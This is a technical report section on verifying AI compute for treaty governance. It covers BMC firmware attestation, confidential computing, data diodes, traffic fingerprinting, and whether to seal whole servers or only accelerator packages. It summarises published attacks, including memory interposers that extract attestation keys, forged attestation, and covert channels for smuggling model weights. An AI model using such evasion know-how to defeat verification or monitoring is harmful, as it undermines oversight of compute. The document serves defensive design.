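### One BMC in three states

Suppose version 8 is a BMC's current firmware. Version 7 has a published flaw that lets an administrator gain root access. The verifier accepts only the hash of version 8, and the BMC might be in any of three states:

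- **Altered:** the owner has changed version 8 in flash and restarted the BMC.
- **Outdated:** the BMC is running the manufacturer's genuine version 7.
- **Compromised in memory:** the BMC started genuine version 8, and the owner then used an undisclosed flaw to run extra code without changing the flash.

The table assumes that a guard chip outside the BMC performs the checks and signs the measurements.

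| State | Signature check at start-up | Minimum version of 8 | Forced restart with re-measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Caught | Missed, if the altered file still gives its version as 8 | Caught, because the hash is unknown |
| Outdated | Missed | Caught | Caught, because the hash belongs to a version the verifier has rejected |
| Compromised in memory | Missed | Missed | Missed, though the restart removes the extra code |

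The first row depends on how much the check covers and when it runs. The Supermicro board that checked its bootloader but not its kernel would have accepted an altered kernel, and a measurement that stopped at the bootloader would have missed the change too. If the owner changes the flash while the BMC is running, the measurement from the last start will still match the code in memory, and only a restart will reveal the change.

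Attestation lets the verifier detect that the outdated BMC is running version 7, while the minimum-version rule would prevent that version from starting. A device's report can also show whether the rule is active. Caliptra's measurements include the fuse that turns off its own rollback protection, so an owner can't hide that a chip's protection is disabled.

The third state is the hardest to detect. The reports before and after the restart both contain the hash of version 8, and both are accurate, because they describe the code that the BMC loaded. The restart clears the BMC's memory, which could set back an intruder who had trouble getting in, but an owner can repeat the attack. If the verifier forced a restart every day and the owner's script needed one minute to regain control, the owner would control the BMC for all but one minute of each day. A malicious file among the BMC's settings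 could eliminate even that gap, unless the measurements covered the settings.

To force a restart, the guard chip should reset the BMC directly rather than rely on the BMC's software to do it. The iLOBleed malware faked firmware upgrades, and compromised software could presumably fake a restart too.

Measuring the BMC repeatedly while it runs might catch some attacks of the third kind. But the verifier would have to distinguish malicious changes from legitimate ones, which is difficult because a running system's memory changes constantly during normal operation, and an attacker may need to alter only some data, such as a list of user privileges, without changing the code.

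### What happened before the check

A correct measurement of a device's current firmware reveals little about what the device ran earlier. CHIPS Alliance gives an example with three versions of Caliptra's firmware, of which A and C are presumed good and B is known to be bad. Caliptra can install updates without restarting the machine. Two devices might both start on A and end up running C, but one updates directly while the other goes through B, where an attacker could exploit the flaw and leave altered data behind.

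Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative measurement as well as a current one. By the chain formula, the cumulative measurement is H(H(0 ‖ A) ‖ C) on the first device and H(H(H(0 ‖ A) ‖ B) ‖ C) on the second. Version B can't erase the evidence that it ran, and the verifier can find B by working through the log.

However, a cold boot resets the record. An owner could run version B for a month, switch the machine off, start version C and then answer the verifier's challenge correctly. Frequent challenges at unpredictable times would make this harder.

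### Where reference values come from

To use a measurement, a verifier needs a reference value to compare it with. DMTF's SPDM standard doesn't cover how these values are supplied. If a manufacturer keeps its values secret, the verifier could take them from a machine it trusts, but a match would show only that another machine runs the same firmware, not that the firmware is safe.

NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* describes how the company publishes reference values for each release in a standard format. The published values are only those that stay the same across machines and configurations. To check a machine's settings, a verifier would need to record the other values itself, probably just before sealing.

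A published hash also doesn't reveal what the firmware does. Open source code and reproducible builds would help. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. The verifier could then review the code, compile it and calculate the reference value without relying on the manufacturer. OpenBMC's public code makes this possible in principle, but manufacturers would also have to release the software they add to it. A company unwilling to publish its code might let inspectors from both sides of a treaty review and compile it on the company's premises and take away only the hash.

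### Whose keys the verifier trusts

In the simplest arrangement, the verifier trusts a device because the manufacturer has certified its key. A manufacturer could therefore deceive the verifier by certifying the key of a program that imitates the device. Between rival states, this raises the same objection as letting the manufacturer alone sign updates.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data-centre hardware, describes an alternative in which another party issues its own certificate for the device's identity. Treaty partners could do this together when they inspect the machine. After that, they would not need the manufacturer's certificate, but they would still have to be sure that the device was real when they first certified it.

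The manufacturer might also have kept a copy of the device's secret. Caliptra partly addresses this by letting the buyer tell the chip, after delivery, to burn new random values into its fuses. The next identity key then depends on both those values and the factory secret, so someone who copied only the factory secret can't work it out. In a governance scheme, the verifier should supervise this step, because CHIPS Alliance warns that an impostor who already has the factory secret could otherwise register a false key.

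Caliptra's own firmware also carries two signatures, one from the manufacturer and one from the chip's owner. Treaty partners could hold the owner's key, which would let them veto updates to the root of trust. Neither measure would reveal a weakness that the manufacturer built into the hardware.

### When the root of trust is flawed

DMTF states that SPDM cannot detect a compromise of the trusted computing base. An attacker who controls the code that takes and signs the measurements can make every report look correct. The flaws in AMD's security controller suggest that this is a realistic concern. Flaws in permanent code are a further problem because the manufacturer can't easily patch them.

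One defence is to keep the root of trust small. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Security* that a hardware root of trust can have a smaller attack surface if it contains little code. Caliptra is much easier to review than a BMC with millions of lines of code, and outsiders have the material they need to review it. CHIPS Alliance (2025) says in its slides that Caliptra's hardware design, permanent code and firmware have all been through an Open Compute Project security audit.

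Open designs protect well against mistakes but less well against sabotage. A verifier can check a firmware file by hashing it, but to confirm that the factory followed the published chip design, it would have to take some finished chips apart and inspect the factory. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that some of the trust must come from design reviews, manufacturing audits and physical security.

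Using two different roots of trust would also help. A verifier could require matching measurements from a guard chip made by one company and a block inside the BMC's processor designed by another. An attacker would then need a flaw in both. Thiergart and colleagues call for the same approach in network encryption, with two devices in series from different suppliers. But in a sealed server, a fault in either root of trust could take an honest owner's machine out of service.

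### How many images a verifier must know

A server like the DGX B200 has about a dozen kinds of component with firmware. Suppose the verifier accepts four versions for each of 12 components. If each component reports separately, the verifier needs 12 × 4 = 48 reference values. If the server reports only one combined hash, there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, acceptable values. Logs solve this problem because the verifier can check each entry against the 48 reference values and then confirm that the entries produce the combined hash.

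Deciding whether each firmware version belongs on the list takes much more work than storing the 48 values, especially when manufacturers release new firmware several times a year. The verifier could instead accept any correctly signed firmware whose security version number, which the DICE certificates can include, is above a minimum. This would greatly shorten the list, but the verifier would rely on the manufacturer's judgement about which versions were safe.

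A better way to reduce the work is to make the guarantee depend on fewer components. If the guarantee relied only on the accelerator and its root of trust, the verifier might need to review only two or three firmware images. The verifier would still have to establish that the other components, including any that can't attest, couldn't interfere with the accelerator or its root of trust.

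## Designs that do not trust the controller or the host

Attesting every component takes a lot of work, and some components can't attest at all. Designers can instead aim for a guarantee that holds even when an attacker fully controls the BMC and the host. They can encrypt the workload so that neither the BMC nor the host can read or alter it, give the BMC less to do, restrict the server's links, or distrust everything in the server and record the traffic on its cables.

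All of these designs take some capability away from the machine's operators, who depend on the BMC for remote troubleshooting and sensor readings. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), lists both among the BMC's jobs. These functions matter more in a sealed server, because nobody is allowed to open it to fix a fault by hand.

### Encrypting the workload

Confidential computing on a host usually protects a whole virtual machine. Intel's version, TDX, encrypts the virtual machine's memory and places a small program signed by Intel between the virtual machine and the hypervisor. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs, but it can't read or change the virtual machine's private memory. In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, the chip's security controller manages the encryption keys. The processor also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each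 page of memory, so the hypervisor can't alter a page or swap it for another.

Both versions shut out the operating system and the BMC. If a compromised BMC could access the host's memory, as the iLO4 could, it would get only encrypted data or an error. It could still cut the power or try to disturb the processor's voltage.

The accelerator needs its own protection because data must leave the host's encrypted memory to reach it. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the driver inside the protected virtual machine checks the GPU's identity and agrees on a key with it. Data then crosses the host's ordinary memory encrypted, and the GPU decrypts it in memory that the host can't read. NVIDIA says that a protected workload receives secrets, such as the key to a model, only after attestation shows that the workload is running the expected software.

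An Anthropic white paper on running models confidentially describes the usual purpose of these designs, which is to assure both a model's owner and a customer with private data that the company running the servers can't see their secrets. Governance is different because the server's owner may also have written the workload. Encryption would then hide a forbidden training run from a verifier as well as it hides a customer's data from a cloud company. The verifier benefits only if attestation shows that the protected program will report accurately on its own work.

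Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are developing such reports. In EQTY's approach, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, hardware keys in the host processor and GPU sign a record of the software the machine first loaded. They also sign a temporary key, which signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check whether a training run happened as the developer claims.

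These records are hard to fake, but nothing forces an owner to create them. Suppose an owner runs its servers in confidential mode for 16 hours a day, then restarts them in ordinary mode for the other eight. The records would be genuine but would omit a third of the computing. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the records with expiring licences, which the regulator would renew only after receiving evidence about the previous period. This would require no new hardware, but the chip maker would have to write and sign accelerator firmware that enforced the licences.

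In early 2025, NVIDIA's confidential mode covered a single server with an Intel or AMD host, and did not yet support the Grace processors in a GB200. The Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends this mode to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and NVLink connections. This would help if the seal enclosed only a single tray, because NVLink traffic leaves the tray and someone outside the seal could otherwise read it. A job that used several racks would also need encryption on the network between them.

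The verifier still has to trust the processors, including their microcode, security controllers and GPU firmware, so the AMD flaws in those layers could defeat the protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the wires to the memory chips, so confidential computing and a physical seal could complement each other.

The features are built into the chips, and much of the difficulty appears to be in using them correctly. VentureBeat cites a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting it. The consortium promotes the technology, so these adoption figures may be high. Even so, 84% of respondents reported difficulty validating attestations.

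Operators can no longer look inside a workload's memory to find out why it crashed. Petrie and Aarne also found that NVIDIA's 2025 version blocked other devices from reading the GPU's memory directly. That would block both an intruder's device and a guarantee processor plugged into a spare slot to monitor the GPU.

### Giving the BMC less to do

Turning off IPMI and the in-band channel is the easiest change, since many BMCs already have settings for one or both. Operators lose some older management tools and the ability to read the BMC's sensors or update its firmware from the host. But an administrator can usually turn these interfaces back on. If the attacker is the owner, the manufacturer would have to remove the interfaces from the firmware and use rollback protection to block the installation of earlier versions.

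A larger change is to take the BMC off the motherboard. The Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) is a standard for a plug-in module that holds the management and security functions. Manufacturers can use one module design with several motherboards, and staff can replace the module without replacing the board. Petrie and Aarne report that NVIDIA's NVL72 racks use a module that is about 10% smaller than the standard but has the same electrical connections.

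A module inside the seal is no longer easy to replace. A designer could leave it outside, where technicians could reach it, and treat it as hostile. But the connector between the module and the server would then cross the tamper boundary, and an owner could attach other equipment to it, so the sealed side would need its own defences, such as a fixed voltage limit and firmware checks that don't involve the BMC. This option seems promising because operators would keep most of their remote controls, but it would need a new enclosure and probably a new board.

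FlexHEG, by contrast, includes an option to use the module as the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne think the module might be simpler to modify than other parts because it matters less to the accelerator's performance, and it might be able to read the accelerator's memory over PCIe. But the module is off the main data path, so its requests may pass through several other components, and a sophisticated attacker might use one of them to return false answers. A guarantee processor in the network card would have direct access to the traffic, so it is a stronger choice for a guarantee about how accelerators work together.

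Oxide, a company that designs its own servers and racks, replaces the BMC with a much smaller service processor. Oxide's *RFD 88*, a public design document, gives the service processor only the jobs that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The machine can't boot without them.
- Safety requires them even when the host has failed.
- They need faster responses than the host can guarantee.
- They would waste the host's computing power.

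Temperature control is the main example. The service processor reads the sensors, adjusts the fans, slows components that are too hot and, if that fails, turns off the main power. More complex jobs, such as keeping an inventory of devices and checking their health, go to the host. Oxide reasons that large programs have more bugs, and that the host has more memory and better debugging tools.

Oxide also uses the service processor to limit what the host can do. Each memory module has a small chip that describes the module to the host at start-up. In its document, Oxide favours connecting these chips only to the service processor, which would pass the descriptions to the host. A compromised host then couldn't rewrite the chips without permission.

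A smaller controller is easier for a verifier to review, but Oxide's division of labour requires more trust in the host. An owner with root access could falsify the device inventory, for example. Operators also get less information when the host is down, although the service processor can still control power and cooling. Oxide sells these machines, but they are general-purpose servers. A company such as NVIDIA would have to redesign its boards and management software to adopt this design.

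Amazon's Nitro system moves trust from the host to separate hardware. Dedicated cards handle networking, storage and other sensitive jobs for the virtual machines Amazon rents out. A security chip on the motherboard controls access to the flash memory that holds firmware, and can restrict the connection between the BMC and the host. A tenant who took over the host's processor would therefore still face barriers to changing the firmware.

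Nitro is the best evidence that this separation is practical, because it has run at very large scale for years. But Amazon designs the cards, signs their firmware and owns the servers, so if Amazon were the company under inspection, the verifier would be relying on hardware that Amazon controls. The network-card version of flexHEG would avoid this, because several parties would have to approve the card's firmware. Replacing the network cards is practical, since Amazon already fits different ones in its NVL72 systems. Under this design, operators could no longer choose their network cards or change the cards' software freely.

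### Restricting the links

An isolated management network is fairly cheap and leaves all of the BMC's functions intact, but it doesn't restrain the owner. To do that, the verifier would need to control a device that sits on the management cable and passes only approved commands. That device would also have to be trusted, and an owner could still try to exploit flaws in how the BMC handles the approved commands.

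A data diode lets data flow in only one direction. One way to build it is to connect a transmitter with no light sensor to a receiver with no laser, so the receiving end has no intended means of replying. The direction of the link determines which management functions still work.

| Function | Diode that only lets data out | Diode that only lets data in |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and power readings | Works | Lost |
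| Remote restart | Lost | Works, but without confirmation |
| Firmware updates and licences | Lost | Works, but without confirmation |
| Viewing and typing at the host's console | Viewing only | Typing only |
| Attestation with a fresh challenge | Lost, because the challenge can't enter | Lost, because the reply can't leave |

The table assumes that someone has redesigned the management software for one-way traffic, since Redfish and IPMI both expect replies.

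An inward diode keeps secrets from leaving through its cable but doesn't protect the BMC from a malicious message. An outward diode stops anyone, including the owner, from attacking through the cable, but it also prevents repairs through it. A site could use one diode in each direction, with a strict filter on the incoming one. Attestation would work again, but the filter would need to be simple enough for both sides to trust.

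RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies data diodes to a whole facility. The design divides the data centre into separate areas and uses diodes and mathematically verified protocols to control what passes between them. It is meant to run trained models while protecting them from the most capable states. RAND says such centres could be built today with proven technologies, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so operators can't yet buy a finished version.

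This design makes a data centre much less flexible. RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as constraints, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices for an AI data centre under threat from a nation-state. They accepted delays and intermittent service, ruled out networking, and kept as few people on site as possible. A company that updates its models every week would struggle with these limits, but a treaty between rivals might justify them for a few sensitive sites.

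The links between accelerators need different treatment because they have to carry huge amounts of data in both directions. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for accelerators to authenticate each other before exchanging data, using keys in their own roots of trust. This authentication doesn't rely on the host, so the host can't introduce a false accelerator. The accelerators also encrypt the traffic between them, so a device on the cable can't read it.

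For data that comes through the host, the draft specifies that the accelerator first removes the host's access to the relevant memory, then decrypts the data and computes. It encrypts the result before restoring the host's access. Even a host administrator can't override this, because the accelerator controls the access rules.

The host may still choose which approved operations the accelerator runs and in what order. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a compromised host could combine harmless operations into one that leaks secrets. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks the sequence of tasks. Another option is to merge many operations into larger ones that reviewers have checked as a whole, which leaves the host fewer operations to combine.

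In the SL5 draft, the defender is an AI company protecting its models from outsiders. The draft's accelerator rules would also help against a dishonest owner, because they exclude the host and BMC from the trusted components. But the rules still rely on trust in the chip maker, because the accelerators accept any firmware it has signed.

This protection would make work less convenient for developers, because in the parts of the network that hold the most valuable models, all code must be tested and signed before it runs, and interactive programming is forbidden. The hardware is a bigger obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues say such hardware features take years to develop, and they list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

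### Recording traffic outside the servers

A verifier could also assume that every chip in the server is dishonest, including the accelerators, and watch the cables instead. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that sits on every connection between a cluster and the outside world. It works roughly as follows:

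1. The device overwrites parts of each network packet that could carry hidden messages, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
2. It hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The owner keeps the contents.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching contents to a secure facility.
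5. The facility repeats the declared computation and checks that it produces the recorded output.

The verifier doesn't need to check everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 0.1% of records false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching the owner. This number doesn't grow with the amount of traffic.

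Each side also has to be sure that the other's equipment does only what it is supposed to do. Cankaya and colleagues use optical splitters, simple glass parts that copy the light in a fibre without a processor. The splitters give the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the owner can confirm that it contains only correct hashes. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's. The device then combines the two, so neither side can control the result.

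A hash can reveal a very short message to someone who hashes every likely message and looks for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

By one estimate, a year of outgoing traffic from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives to store it would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate leaves out spare copies and the machines to run the drives, but it also assumes very wasteful storage. Cost therefore doesn't look like the main obstacle.

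Data hidden in traffic that looks legitimate is a harder problem. The table gives estimates for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity, except for packet timing, where the estimate is for a single fast link.

| Where an owner could hide data | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Small variations in a model's output | 40 megabits a second | Make the computation exactly repeatable |
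| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 19 bits per window, with more possible through their order | Fix the number and order of packets |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Investigate unusual failure rates |

At 40 megabits a second, an owner could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable computation would prevent most of this leakage, and Cankaya and colleagues cite an open-source implementation by the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that it can work at scale.

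The BMC's readings create a similar problem. Nobody can recompute a fan speed or a GPU's temperature later, so a compromised BMC could encode data in the last digits. If each of the 200,000 GPUs sent one reading a second with four unpredictable bits, the readings could carry 800 kilobits a second, enough to leak a terabyte in about 116 days. With one reading a minute, it would take 19 years. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want the rules to limit such data. Operators could keep detailed readings inside the monitored area but would have to send less of this data outside. Remote repair would also be harder, because the record would have to account for every byte that left during a technician's session.

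Management cables count as connections to the outside world. An owner who left one BMC socket connected to an unmonitored network could bypass the whole system. The verifier also has to prevent hidden radios and other secret links, so the physical boundary has to be the room or building rather than the server. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya calls for cameras or guards, radio and acoustic sensors, and random inspections. The monitored area could be small enough to hold only a few hundred accelerators for running models, but training would need a larger area or additional recorders inside it.

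The secure facility has to rerun AI workloads, so it can't consist only of simple parts. Cankaya suggests three small, isolated clusters on the owner's site, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters would receive the same data and release a verdict only if they agreed. Within each cluster, a simple trusted device could send work to an ordinary, untrusted accelerator without revealing the answer the owner claimed, so a dishonest accelerator wouldn't know which answer to fake.

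This approach does not rely on trusting the BMC, host or accelerator, and is the most complete answer to the flaws in all three. It could also work with existing servers. Cankaya aims to keep the cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's, and ideally below 1%, and to deploy the system within weeks or months of a decision. Nobody has yet built and tested the complete device, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Harack and colleagues expect that the wider task of installing verification hardware and checking compliance with rules on data-centre AI could become possible within a few years of serious effort.

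Recording traffic also can't stop a computation. An owner could run a forbidden workload and send out only a short result, such as a yes or no, so Cankaya and colleagues say the verifier would need a separate check on how much computing the machines had done. An owner willing to break the rules openly could disconnect the recorders and keep using the accelerators, unless the accelerators required a licence to run.

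## Does sealing a whole server enlarge its attack surface?

Sealing a whole server makes physical attacks harder and doesn't create new ways to attack it through software. The attack surface grows when designers also trust everything inside the seal, because an attacker might then break the guarantee through any service on the BMC or any program on the host. The larger seal also means that one breach exposes several accelerators, and it makes the server hard to repair because nobody may open it.

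### Measuring an attack surface

Computer scientists can measure an attack surface by dividing the ways in and out of a system into three groups:

- methods, which are functions that take input from outside or send output there, such as the BMC function that installs firmware
- channels, which carry that input and output, such as a network socket
- data items that both the system and outsiders can use, such as a saved settings file

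Some of these matter much more than others, so each one gets a weight:

contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

Damage potential reflects what an attacker could do by misusing the item, so a function that runs with root privileges scores higher than one with an ordinary user's rights. Effort reflects the access the attacker must first obtain. Adding up the contributions in each group gives three totals, which together measure the attack surface.

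The result depends on who is attacking. Suppose the BMC's firmware-installation function scores 5 for damage. An outsider who must steal an administrator's password might face an effort of 5, so the function contributes 5/5 = 1. For an owner who already has the password, the effort is 1, so the function contributes 5/1 = 5.

A seal makes physical attacks take more effort. In an open server, attaching a probe to the memory might score 5 for damage and 1 for effort. Dividing damage by effort gives a contribution of 5 to the attack surface. If the enclosure raises the effort to 20, the contribution falls to 0.25. The firmware function's contribution doesn't change, because an attacker reaches it through a cable.

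These scores depend on judgement, and they measure opportunities for attack rather than actual flaws. A small attack surface can still contain a severe flaw. For example, the signature check on AMD's microcode was a single narrow interface, but its failure let an attacker change how the processor carried out instructions.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

Three designs combine the tamper boundary and the trusted part in different ways:

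- Package seal: the boundary encloses only the accelerator package, which contains the AI chip and its memory. The verifier trusts the package and treats the rest of the server as hostile.
- All-trusted server: the boundary encloses the whole server, and the guarantee depends on everything in it.
- Limited-trust server: the boundary encloses the whole server, but the guarantee depends only on the accelerators and the circuit that detects tampering. It has to hold even if an attacker controls the BMC and the host.

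The table shows what an owner could use to attack the trusted part in each design.

| Interface | Package seal | All-trusted server | Limited-trust server |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | | | |
| Host memory modules | Exposed, but the guarantee doesn't use them | Behind the seal | Behind the seal |
| Wires between the host and accelerators | Exposed | Behind the seal | Behind the seal |
| Accelerator voltage regulators | Exposed | Behind the seal | Behind the seal, though the BMC may reach them |
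| Debug connectors and flash chips on the board | Exposed | Behind the seal | Behind the seal |
| Power and cooling supplies | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| **Software** | | | |
| BMC network services | Outside the trusted part | Direct route into the trusted part | Outside the trusted part |
| Host network services, boot firmware and users' programs | Outside the trusted part | Direct route into the trusted part | Outside the trusted part |
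| Host commands to the accelerator | Hostile input | Internal, until someone compromises the host | Hostile input |
| BMC messages to the accelerator | Hostile input | Internal, until someone compromises the BMC | Hostile input |
| Accelerator firmware updates | Possible route | Possible route | Possible route |
| Traffic from accelerators in other servers | Possible route | Possible route | Possible route |

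The package seal and the limited-trust server have the same software interfaces, but the limited-trust server exposes fewer physical ones. Sealing the whole server instead of just the package therefore reduces the attack surface if the trusted part stays the same. A compromised BMC inside the enclosure might still change an accelerator's voltage, but if only the package were sealed, the owner could do that directly with a wire.

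The all-trusted server has by far the largest software attack surface. It includes IPMI, Redfish, network boot and the host's operating system, as well as the many flaws researchers have found in BMCs. This design also makes no sense if the owner keeps root access to the host, because the owner would then already be inside the trusted part. The verifier would therefore have to hold every administrator password and let the owner do little more than submit work.

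Encryption can protect some of the wires that a package seal leaves exposed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that in the GPUs' confidential mode, the hardware encrypts both the link to the host processor and the NVLink connections between GPUs. Someone probing those wires would see only encrypted data.

The host still has some influence over the connections between GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines a B300 system in which the host manages the switches linking eight GPUs. A tenant can check that the GPUs are in confidential mode and that the connections are healthy, but attestation does not yet cover the program that manages the switches or the routes it has set. A verifier who distrusts the host therefore shouldn't rely on its report of which GPUs are working together.

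### Devices that fit between a processor and its memory

Exposed memory is the best argument for a larger boundary. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory module and its socket. All three defeated protections meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Protection attacked | Main result |
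|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and a signing key from a protected AMD virtual machine |

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that two of the attacks exploit the same shortcut in memory encryption. A processor that writes the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result both times. TEE.fail records these results and works out which value each one represents. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can use one to reach data protected under the other.

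Processor makers accepted this weakness so they could protect more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that Intel's earlier protection for personal computers was stronger but covered only 512 megabytes. To cover up to a terabyte in the server version, Intel gave up checks that would detect altered or outdated data.

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, warns that someone with brief access to a motherboard, such as a data-centre maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* emphasises that the WireTap attackers needed only second-hand electronics. Chuang and colleagues had similar success with newer memory, although earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

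TEE.fail also required control of the host's operating system, so that the researchers could place the data they wanted on the memory module they were watching. That requirement would stop a technician who had only a few minutes with the machine, but not an owner, who has both the server and its root password.

With an Intel key from one fully updated machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestation reports for software running with no protection. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own, and the forged Intel report hid the mismatch.

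Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 as affected. The DGX B200 uses fifth-generation Xeons. Battering RAM and WireTap affected only an older generation with DDR4 memory.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact DDR5 attack board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which made it easier to notice. The new board makes the memory discard selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The researchers used this to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX.

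Manufacturers don't plan to fix most of these weaknesses in existing processors. Intel (2025) says its memory encryption wasn't meant to prevent such attacks, though an optional integrity mode on recent Xeons gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD also considers them out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in current chips.

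The manufacturers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who can choose a provider with good guards. *TEE Anchor* likewise says that machines in tightly guarded data centres should resist these attacks better. In governance, however, the guards may work for the party being inspected. A seal around the whole server would keep the owner away from the memory sockets, which neither a software update nor the owner's own security staff can do.

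The benefit of sealing the whole server depends on which components the guarantee relies on. An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory is inside its package, with no socket for an interposer. A guarantee that relied only on the accelerator would gain nothing from sealing the host's memory, although it would still benefit from sealing the accelerator's voltage regulators and debug connectors. A guarantee that relied on confidential computing in the host processor would need the larger seal.

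### The same results without opening the box

Even a perfect seal around the host's memory would leave confidential computing open to software attacks. An owner who controls the hypervisor can sometimes get the same results as they would with an interposer.

One such attack, published in September 2026, defeats AMD's SEV-SNP. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that the processor's security controller has to set up SEV-SNP's table of who owns each page of memory. The attack redirects the controller's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the controller's checks pass even though the real table has not been set up. A malicious hypervisor can then read and alter a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge its attestation reports.

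*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a different attack on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, known as Milan. The researchers used only software to exploit flaws in the security controller and in the circuit that manages the chip's fuses, and extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD uses a different key for each firmware version, but someone with the secret could derive the key for a version that fixes the flaws and falsely claim to be running it.

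Both attacks target AMD processors, so they don't show that a DGX B200 or a GB200 has the same weaknesses. But they do make it risky to treat a sealed host as untrusted while relying on its processor to isolate a workload, because the processor's security controller and its keys must still be trusted. A limited-trust server would be more secure if it kept its signing keys in the accelerator or in a separate guarantee processor.

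### How much to put in one enclosure

Speed is the main practical reason to seal something larger than a chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it might take one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs. Older chips would then have to become obsolete, so the total delay would be 3.7 to 7.9 years. An enclosure around a tray or rack needs less help from the chip's manufacturer, and one standard size could fit several models.

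Cooling is also easier when the enclosure wall is farther from the chip. A wall between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A larger enclosure could hold the plate and a closed coolant loop, which would pass heat to a second loop at the wall. For air-cooled machines, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. Both solutions add openings or joints that an attacker could study.

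There are two security objections to larger enclosures. An attacker who gets through one wall reaches several GPUs, and a larger wall has more room for flaws. The first objection is stronger because it applies no matter how well the wall is built. The second depends more on the design, since a large plain panel may be easier to protect than a small enclosure crowded with connectors.

Ansari describes the opposite extreme, a design with about 10,000 small security blocks spread across a single chip. Together they would take up less than 1% of an NVIDIA H100. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them, but they would be exposed across the chip's surface, with no single wall protecting them. Ansari thinks one guarantee processor in an enclosure would be easier to harden physically but would create a single point of failure.

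Repairs become harder as the enclosure grows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of accelerators fail each year and that failures are independent. The chance that an enclosure with *n* accelerators has at least one failure is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5% of accelerators fail each year, independently of one another, the chance that a sealed unit contains at least one failed accelerator after a year is 5% for a unit with one accelerator, 34% for eight and 98% for 72. In a fleet of 10,000 accelerators with eight per server, about 421 of the 1,250 servers would contain a failed accelerator after a year. Opening them all would expose 3,368 accelerators to replace about 500.

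Spare capacity would greatly reduce the number of servers needing attention. If each server could keep working with seven accelerators, only those with two or more failures would need it, about 72 in the first year. Petrie and Aarne think tolerating a failure is easier in systems like the NVL72, where accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

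Harack and colleagues compare enclosing individual chips, "pods" of dozens to hundreds of chips, data centres in shipping containers, and full data centres, but they do not discuss a single server separately.

| Enclosure | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Governs the smallest useful unit | Large models need many chips, so one chip reveals little about the whole job |
| Pod | Matches a group of chips that work together on training or running models | Chips fail often, and an inspector may have to watch each repair |
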